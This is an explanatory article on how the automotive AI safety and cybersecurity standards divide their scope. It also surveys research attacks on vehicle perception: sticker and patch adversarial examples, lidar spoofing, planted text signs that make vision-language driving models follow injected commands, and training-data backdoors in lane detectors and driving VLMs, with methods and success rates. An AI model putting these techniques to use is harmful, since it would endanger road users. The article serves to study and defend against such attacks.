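# ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434: adversarial attacks and the security of automotive AI

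## What do ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover, and where is the line between them?

ISO/PAS 8800 is a guidance document on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024. ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. ISO published it in August 2021 with SAE International, an association of engineers. Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that a trained model in a car is safe enough for the road, and ISO/SAE 21434 to protect the car's electronics from attackers.

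The two subjects overlap in perception, the part of a driving system that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road. Perception relies heavily on deep neural networks, which learn their task from examples. A network that reads speed-limit signs may misread one because low sun washes out the picture or because somebody has put stickers on the sign to fool it. Nothing in the car has broken in either case. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, trace both kinds of error to the same sensitivity to small disturbances, and argue that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully covers the resulting failures on its own.

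An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to make the trained model misbehave. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, match such attacks to functions that cars already have. They list adversarial examples as the possible attack on traffic-sign recognition, and both kinds as possible attacks on object detection in automated driving. Poisoning also threatens software that predicts the health of an electric car's battery, where no camera is involved.

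### The four documents

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the oldest of the relevant standards. It covers functional safety, which means protection from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. Malfunctions can come from random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that fails with age, or from systematic faults, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the car. Engineers rate the hazards in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) by estimating how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether a driver could still regain control.

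A system can also endanger people without having a fault. For example, a camera may work as intended but still fail to distinguish a pale lorry from a pale sky. ISO 21448 covers such limits, which engineers call functional insufficiencies. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) summarises their two forms as an incomplete specification and performance below what the task requires.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers both concerns for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on any of the vehicle's electronics.

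| Document | Cause of harm | Example in a traffic-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware or software | A failing memory chip corrupts the output |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | The camera cannot resolve signs in heavy rain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Faults and functional insufficiencies of AI elements | The training images contain too few snow-covered signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Deliberate attacks | An intruder alters the detector's software through the car's wireless connection |

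The table does not include a road sign altered with stickers because that case is harder to classify. The intruder in the last row breaks into the car, which is clearly a cybersecurity matter. Someone who puts stickers on a sign never touches the car, and exploits a weakness that safety engineers already have to study.

According to BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering*, ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's first concept through production, operation and maintenance to decommissioning. It applies to electronic systems in series-produced vehicles if their development or modification began after the standard was published. Manufacturers must show an orderly process for finding and treating risks, but the standard prescribes no particular technology, so they choose their own defences. This approach is sensible because methods of attack change,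 and ISO/SAE (2021) list keeping up with evolving attacks among their aims. It also means the scope includes no required level of resistance to adversarial examples.

The central method in ISO/SAE 21434 is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each attack by the damage it could do and how easy it is to carry out. Damage here means more than it does in the safety standards. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, lists financial, operational and privacy harm alongside safety, so the theft of an owner's personal data counts even if nobody gets hurt.

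HORIBA MIRA (2026), a British vehicle-engineering company, describes a scheme of cybersecurity assurance levels that determine how thorough the work has to be. Each cybersecurity goal receives a level based on the possible damage and the route an attacker would take. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its level, and an electronic control unit has to meet the highest level among its requirements. A low level allows a manufacturer to use less rigorous methods, but conformity with ISO/SAE 21434 remains mandatory at every level.

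### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a provisional kind of ISO document. According to HORIBA MIRA (2025), a PAS lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three. The first term of ISO/PAS 8800 therefore ends in December 2027, and an extension would end in December 2030.

The provisional form of ISO/PAS 8800 suits its contents. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, each project has to write its own assurance argument, a structured case made of claims and evidence that the remaining risk of its particular system is acceptable, and the document focuses on principles for building one.

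ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in its AI elements. The last two categories carry over from ISO 26262. An output insufficiency occurs when the model runs correctly on working hardware but its answer is still not good enough, much like the camera that misses the pale lorry.

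In ISO/PAS 8800, the AI elements are the trained model and the AI system around it, such as a sign detector together with the software that crops and rescales its images. If a roadside unit detects objects and sends the results to passing cars, the effect on those cars is within the scope, but the development of the unit is not. The document deals mainly with machine learning and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, although most of the attack research is on these models.

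ISO/PAS 8800 is in one way wider in scope than ISO 21448, which applies only to functions that need awareness of the traffic situation. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that contains AI, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers and ISO 21448 does not. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers a similar case, an AI system that estimates the charge left in a battery, and uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors. In that paper, ISO 26262 governs the surrounding system, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once that system's safety requirements have been passed down to the AI system. Developers then feed what they learn about the model back to the system level, where the requirements may have to change.

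According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which belong to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents. It therefore includes neither a HARA nor a TARA. The developer of a sign detector starts from requirements that other people have derived, so the quality of the result, including its resistance to attacks, depends on what those people considered.

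*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this dependence. ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that existing standards do not supply that breakdown for level 3 automation, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. The criticism concerns accidents, but it applies more strongly to attacks, because the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 names the standards that accident-related requirements come from and names no source for attack-related ones.

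### Where the line runs

ISO makes the scope, contents list, foreword and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 freely available. None of these parts refers the reader to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. The introduction ends with a table of five related publications: a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC 22989), a general report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC TR 5469), ISO 26262, ISO 21448, and a specification for automated driving (ISO/TS 5083). ISO/SAE 21434 is not among them, and the word "cybersecurity" does not occur.

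The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 suggests the same. Its fifteen clauses and eight annexes include headings on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation, but none on security or attacks. The closest is a heading on preventing misuse in the field. ISO released a draft in August 2024 with fuller headings for the annexes, including "Robust learning" and the treatment of data unlike the training data. Methods under such headings could well make an attacker's work harder, but their inclusion doesn't show whether anyone has to test them against an attacker.

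The declared scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which is free to read, does not include cybersecurity. The definitions, numbered clauses or bibliography may still refer to ISO/SAE 21434, but those parts are available only for purchase. Trade articles sometimes claim broader coverage. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* presents cybersecurity as an area that the document addresses, with an emphasis on robust protective measures. Neither the scope nor the introduction supports that description.

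The omission is less surprising given the older standards. ISO 26262 added some material on cybersecurity in its 2018 revision, but according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), it covers only the interface from functional safety to cybersecurity, so safety engineers have to coordinate with security engineers but do not take over their work.

ISO 21448 comes closer to the problem because it considers human behaviour. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) describes the first version of ISO 21448 as covering technological shortcomings and foreseeable misuse by the driver, and assigns deliberate interference to ISO/SAE 21434. Foreseeable misuse includes a driver trusting a lane-keeping system too much and looking at a phone. A stranger who paints false lane markings is interfering deliberately, which needs a different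 kind of analysis even if the resulting crash is the same. ISO/PAS 8800 describes itself as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and appears to have inherited this division along with their methods.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025), shows that ISO could have covered more of cybersecurity in ISO/PAS 8800. The same subcommittee prepared both documents, and ISO/TS 5083 was published in April 2025, four months after ISO/PAS 8800. Its foreword lists connections to cybersecurity concerns among the main changes from the previous document, its scope includes an outline of cybersecurity considerations, and its contents include a passage on cybersecurity monitoring during operation.

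Annex B of that specification applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, which makes it the natural place to cover both AI safety and AI security. In March 2023 Simkin gave its draft title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", and it was the only part of the drafts that was meant to treat the two together. The published annex is called "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI)". The foreword gives no reason for the change, and the new title does not prove that any material was removed.

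ISO/PAS 8800 covers accidental failures, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate ones. This division works well for an intruder who rewrites software, but less well for a sign altered with stickers. The detector gives a wrong answer on working hardware, which looks like an output insufficiency by any ordinary reading, and the public scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not distinguish by who put the stickers there. On this reading, a careful developer would have to deal with adversarial examples under ISO/PAS 8800 alone.

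Attacks are hard to rate in a HARA, which needs an estimate of exposure. Engineers can work out from weather and traffic data how often a car meets low sun, but no comparable rate exists for an attacker, who picks the time and place and repeats whatever works. A TARA instead rates how easy the attack is, which ISO/PAS 8800 has no evident means of doing, since it leaves risk analysis to others. ISO/PAS 8800 can contribute evidence of robustness, meaning how well the model keeps its performance when its input is disturbed, and ISO/SAE 21434 can contribute an account of who might disturb the input and how.

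Even specialists who set out to use both methods find them hard to keep apart. Pavlitska and colleagues ran a HARA, which covers accidental hazards, and a TARA, which covers attacks, side by side on a perception module. Their HARA includes misclassification caused by crafted adversarial inputs, while their TARA includes a data shift that leads to missed detections without an attacker. This is more a sign that the categories don't fit neural networks very well than a mistake. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers a reason: safety and security are more closely tied in AI systems than in other electronics, because an AI system is exposed to its surroundings and processes whatever comes in.

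Other standards bodies have begun to write about attacks on AI directly. Wooderson and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 27090, which is intended to give guidance on security threats to AI systems, and a European counterpart. The European draft, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, names data poisoning and adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. Both documents are general rather than specific to cars. Wooderson and colleagues place ISO/PAS 8800 under AI safety standards and discuss security standards separately.

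### Legal weight

The two documents also differ in the consequences for a manufacturer that ignores them. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a new vehicle type before it can go on sale, and UN Regulation 155 has made cybersecurity management a condition of that approval. The regulation came into force in January 2021. According to NCC Group, it became mandatory in the EU for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the authorities intervene with tests or recalls if they doubt the certification.

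ISO/SAE 21434 is presented in its introduction as a way to implement a cybersecurity management system, which the regulation requires, but the standard itself is not law. A manufacturer that has followed it has most of its paperwork ready when the authority asks how it finds and handles threats. However, the authority looks at the whole vehicle, and a manufacturer's process can satisfy it even if no one has tested whether stickers can fool the sign detector.

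ISO/PAS 8800 has no comparable place in the UN rules, although ISO (2021) presented the project to GRVA, the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles, in September 2021, more than three years before publication. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues reported that the UN forum for vehicle regulations was discussing possible rules for AI in vehicles, but that their content and timing were unclear.

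*AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, a paper before the UN Economic Commission for Europe, proposes a future "ISO 8800 (2029)" as a common framework to help manufacturers comply with the EU's AI Act and future UN requirements. This proposal for a successor gives the 2024 document no legal standing. For now, weak cybersecurity management can keep a car off the European market under Regulation 155, but a weak assurance argument for the car's AI carries no such penalty under that regulation. A company with limited staff therefore has an obvious reason to work on cybersecurity management first.

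### The revision

ISO has already begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800. On 10 February 2026 it moved the document to stage 90.92, the code for a document due for revision. ISO first planned a new two-part specification but abandoned it, and the entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* closed on 16 March. ISO had opened a proposal for a full International Standard on 3 March, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts as projects under the new name "AI Safety".

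ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. Part 2 is meant to set general requirements and a safety lifecycle for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. If the UNECE paper's 2029 date is right, the new standard will arrive more than a year after the first term of ISO/PAS 8800 ends, and ISO will have to extend ISO/PAS 8800 to avoid a gap.

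Neither of the new scopes mentions attacks or cybersecurity, but one change of wording could matter. Where the 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, the new series is to address undesired behaviour "due to AI errors". The stickered sign would come under the safety standard if an AI error means any wrong output, whatever its cause, but would stay outside it, as now, if the term covers only errors arising from development, hardware or ordinary road conditions. Part 1 will have to settle the definition, and work on it has only just started.

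## What can an attacker do to a vehicle's perception on the road?

Stickers can fool a sign detector because a neural network combines a very large number of input values, and an attacker can choose small changes to those values that all push the result in the same direction. Researchers first studied this on digital images, where an attacker can alter every pixel. An attack on the road is harder because the attacker controls only a few objects in view and the model is only one part of the car.

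### Why adversarial examples exist

A model receives a digital image as a list of numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that turns an ordinary image x into an adversarial example x' in one step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

L is the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. For each input value, the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same small amount ε, up where an increase makes the answer worse and down where a decrease does. The calculation takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training.

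The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that every weight has size 0.01, with some positive and some negative, and that the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Each change moves the score by only 0.00004 or so. But the attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, so the contributions all add up:

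150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half push the score up and half push it down. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size (one standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can raise its confidence in a wrong answer from 5% to 95%. A shift of 0.015 would change the 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Random noise would have to be 388 times larger to match the effect of the deliberate change, and noise that large would exceed the whole range from black to white.

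Tests with random disturbances are therefore poor evidence of how a system will respond to deliberate ones, even if a developer adds sensor noise to thousands of test images and finds no new errors. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained networks to read handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

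Researchers disagree about how far the linear calculation explains the weakness of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The calculation still proves that a large number of inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, but it is probably not the full explanation for deep networks, even though the one-step formula fools them in practice.

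In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, which is needed to compute the gradient. Carmakers keep their models secret, but an adversarial example computed on one model often fools others trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore compute the example on a substitute model, and it may also fool the car's model. This black-box attack is the more realistic threat to a production car.

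### From digital images to road signs

An attacker at the roadside can alter a sign but cannot change the scenery behind it or directly set pixel values in the camera's image. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, and the viewing angle and light change. The camera may not pick up very faint changes to the sign, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. A physical-world attack therefore needs visible marks that keep working under these conditions. Researchers look for a single pattern that fools the model across many views of the same object, rather than in just one image.

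Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In a stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the model misread it in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second set of stickers, which looked like ordinary graffiti, worked in two thirds of the stationary images.

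These numbers come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers had built the model themselves and had full access to it. The model was a classifier, which names the sign in an already cropped picture, and the researchers cropped the pictures by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the model classified the stop sign as a 45 mph sign in about 70% of cases. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection within months. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarises that paper as finding that the stickers that fooled the classifier did not fool the best detectors of the time.

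Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. All of these attacks work on a model trained on clean data, whereas a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the training before a roadside object can trigger it.

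### What the rest of the car does

A broader objection is that fooling a model may not change what the car does. Driving software tracks objects from frame to frame and checks them against maps and data from other sensors before it plans a manoeuvre. These steps may filter out an error in a single frame.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published attacks on four detectors inside a model of a full driving system, with tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it showed that attacks could make the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the driving. The 2026 paper also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver would have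 had time to react. The 2023 paper also proposed a stronger attack that takes the whole driving system into account, so the failure of older attacks does not guarantee that newer ones will fail.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They computed the patterns on two substitute models, then drove the cars at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of method, substitute model, car and sign, each of which they tested three times.

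Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the two successful combinations used the Eykholt method, which had a reported rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar models. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published success rates are therefore poor predictors of whether an attack will work on a particular car.

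Part of the reason may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a normal sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

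This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a fake one. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to fool the car every time it could detect the sign, but a fake sign needs to work only once. If a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign, and the attack works 90% of the time on each, the real sign stays hidden in only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign gets through almost every time. At 50% per chance, hiding succeeds in about one approach in a thousand. Successive camera frames look alike, so real chances are not independent and the true gap is smaller. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the reported success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once they counted the effect of memory, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

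Memory cannot explain every failed attack, however. The only car without it resisted all the attacks, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the carmakers' models probably also matter. Wang and colleagues tested only one model from each of four brands. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the sales of five brands. They also judged an attack's success by the sign on the driver's display, not by whether the car braked.

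In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested an attack more directly, on a converted Audi Q5 that drove itself around a closed test site in Karlsruhe. They placed printed patches under traffic lights, where a poster might hang, to make a red light look green to the car's detector. Its software combines detections from several cameras with a stored map of the traffic lights and checks them over time.

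These checks stopped several kinds of attack. The software ignored lights that appeared where the map had none, and treated the state of a light that vanished as unknown. Where two or more lights applied to the car's lane, the reading from the unaltered light took precedence over the reading from the altered one. Under a clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the software's confidence in the right answer.

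In overcast weather at a junction with a single light, the attack sometimes made the car drive on towards the red light without slowing down. As the car got closer, the software's reading of the light kept switching between red and green, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. The checks always corrected the error within the last two metres, but by then the car could only make a dangerous stop beyond the line, inside the junction.

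Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rate for these drives. The distances are also unclear, because the set-up description gives a range of 1 to 7 metres, but the results place the most reliable deception further away. The team had full access to the detector and prepared the patches with pictures of the lights at the site, which is more than most attackers would have. The experiment is still good evidence that a printed patch can get past tracking and a map and change what a car does.

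### Lidar at driving speed

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. In a spoofing attack, an attacker shines another laser at the sensor to overwrite its measurements, which can remove real objects from the data or add false ones. The attack does not depend on a weakness in a trained model, since even a perfect detector would miss a pedestrian who is absent from its data.

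Until recently, researchers had shown lidar spoofing only indoors or at walking pace. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks an approaching car from about 110 metres away. On a private road, a human drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, while the device tried to erase the pedestrian from the lidar's data. The team repeated the experiment with a lidar that varies the timing of its pulses to recognise its own signals, a feature called pulse fingerprinting.

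| Distance to pedestrian | Standard lidar: hidden by attack | Standard lidar: detected without attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: hidden by attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

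The attack rates in the table are for 60 km/h. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly. With the standard lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was nearly within that distance. The detector easily detected the pedestrian when the device was off.

With the lidar with fingerprinting, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres even without an attack, so a 50% success rate at that range does not show that the attack had any effect. The clearest evidence that the attack works on this sensor comes from beyond 50 metres, where the detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack.

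In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car without the attack, but hit the mock car when attacked. When the team instead added a false wall to the data, the vehicle stopped and did not move while the attack lasted. The crash happened at 5 km/h, a limit the team chose to avoid damage, so no single experiment combined high speed with self-driving.

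The vehicle also detected objects by lidar alone. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, describes a path from lidar spoofing to a collision that requires lidar to dominate when the car combines its sensors. A car that gave enough weight to its cameras or radar might have stopped. Sato and colleagues agree that using different types of sensor could help, but consider current sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence.

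Their device is expensive, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a cheaper attack that redirects the lidar's own beams with ordinary mirrors. The mirrors could add false objects to the lidar data or remove real ones, and they caused hazardous driving behaviour in tests with Autoware and a simulator.

### Driving models that read text

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and reasons about them in words. It can read text in the scene, so it may also follow instructions that an attacker has written there. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with human-readable signs. They did not need access to the model's internals, but they assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions.

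They first tried the attack on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. With GPT-4o as the model, their signs produced the action they wanted on 81.8% of the images. Showing the model a command was often not enough. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, the model ignored a sign telling it to proceed, but obeyed when the same word appeared in different colours.

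Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the robot in front and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. The signs had less effect on InternVL, a smaller open model, whose error rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the robot and 42.1% with one beside the path. These percentages measure the commands the models gave in response to photographs, not collisions. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may respond differently.

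The model's explanations are more worrying than the percentages. In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Better tracking or an extra sensor would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle. An emergency brake that does not depend on the language model could still help prevent a collision.

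Burbano and colleagues tested the full chain from sign to movement with a simulated drone. The drone always chose a clear rooftop over one covered in debris. When they put a sign on the debris-covered rooftop, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Attacks on these models don't have to use commands. *PhysPatch* (2025) used patterned patches to change a model's choice between braking, accelerating, turning and going straight on. The patches succeeded in 37.4% of cases with GPT-4o and in between 23% and 39% with two other models. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the scene to make a robot's model reason for too long. A correct decision to brake is of little use if it comes late, and a test that only counts wrong answers would not detect the delay.

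An attacker can also deceive a vehicle for a whole journey. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car drives ahead of the victim vehicle and displays patches that steer the victim towards a destination the attacker chose. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small model car. The objection about single frames is weaker here, because the attacker stays in view and can keep adjusting the attack.

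The simulator result matters because developers are moving from separate modules towards end-to-end systems, in which one model turns camera images into driving decisions. Such a system may lack the separate tracking and map checks that protected the car in Karlsruhe. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little work on how end-to-end systems hold up under attack when each decision affects what the car sees next.

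### Use on public roads

Wang, Pavlitska, Sato, Burbano and their colleagues report no malicious use of these attacks on public roads. Their vehicle tests took place at low speed, on closed sites or on a private road. Sato and colleagues nevertheless see no major technical obstacle to using their lidar device against self-driving cars in traffic, though they accept that companies such as Waymo may have defences. Before publishing, they warned manufacturers of self-driving cars, and Wang and colleagues warned the maker of the car that missed the stop sign.

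## How can training data be poisoned, and would the data rules of ISO/PAS 8800 reveal it?

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a weakness in the model during training, while an attacker at the roadside has to find one in the finished model. Wooderson and colleagues point out that poisoning the data does not require access to the algorithm. Crude poisoning, such as adding many false labels, makes the model less accurate overall, which ordinary tests reveal. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model goes wrong only when a chosen trigger is in view.

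### How training creates a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to misread any stop sign that carries a small yellow square. The attacker edits a yellow square into a few hundred training pictures of stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". The developer then trains the detector on these pictures along with thousands of untouched ones.

Training adjusts the model to make its total loss as small as possible, and the total now has two parts:

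total loss = loss on clean images + loss on poisoned images

The model has to read ordinary stop signs correctly to reduce the first part, and give a different answer for almost identical pictures to reduce the second. The yellow square is the only consistent difference between them, so training strongly links it to the wrong label. The two aims do not conflict because the clean images contain no yellow squares. The finished model can therefore score as well as an unpoisoned one on clean images but misread a real stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it.

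### The lane-detection experiments of 2022

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The cones were close together in the neighbouring lane, one upright and the other on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the team found no such arrangement in the traffic datasets they inspected.

The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images (0.55% to 2.8%) by adding the cones and redrawing a lane boundary to lead the wrong way. They then trained four kinds of lane detector and measured the average angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel.

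| Detector | Unpoisoned model, cones in view | 20 poisoned images, no cones | 20 poisoned images, cones in view | 100 poisoned images, cones in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

A car that held a 20-degree error for 10 metres would end up about 3.4 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. The first 20 images caused most of the error, and 80 more added at most five degrees.

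Someone who looked closely at these images could spot the false boundaries, so Han and colleagues also developed a version with labels that match the full-size images. It relies on the fact that developers usually shrink images to a fixed size before training. The team slightly altered a picture of a right-hand bend, which still looked normal at full size and showed no cones. When the training software shrank the picture, it turned into a left-hand bend with cones, but the label still described a right-hand bend. Models trained on such pictures were wrong by 21 to 35 degrees on average when the cones were in view.

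This attack works only if the attacker knows how the software shrinks images. That is a small obstacle, because 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods, and an attacker can prepare pictures for both. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into trees. The team shows its road tests in pictures and videos but gives no success rate.

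The defences they tried did not work. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Light pruning left the backdoor in place, and heavier pruning ruined the model's performance on clean images as well. Neural Cleanse and STRIP did not apply because they examine which class a model predicts, whereas a lane detector predicts lines. A sign detector does predict classes, so its developer could at least try them.

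### Attacks on newer driving models

Later work made the triggers harder to recognise. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses shapeless patches that resemble mud on the road or the lens, so the trigger still works when the viewpoint or weather changes. Real mud on a lens could presumably set off such a backdoor with no attacker nearby. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way several other vehicles move around the victim. A reviewer who checks training images one at a time would have little chance of noticing it.

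In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases, and with 10% it succeeded every time. In the smaller of the two models they tested, five of seven measures of answer quality on clean data improved at every level of poisoning, so a developer checking those five for falling scores would not have noticed the attack.

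The graffiti contributed little to this result, however. In the larger model, the Chinese question alone worked in 95% of cases on average, and the graffiti alone in about 12%. A roadside attacker can paint a wall but cannot change the language in which a car's software questions its model, so the headline rates overstate the physical threat.

A stronger example is an attack on a world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video so that a second model can plan a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of a clip and left the next four unedited, so the model learned that this rider disappears. When the rider appeared in tests, the poisoned system both erased the rider from its prediction and planned to drive on in 70.0% of cases with 2.5% of the training data poisoned, and in 86.2% with 5% poisoned. The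 rate for a clean model was 12.5%.

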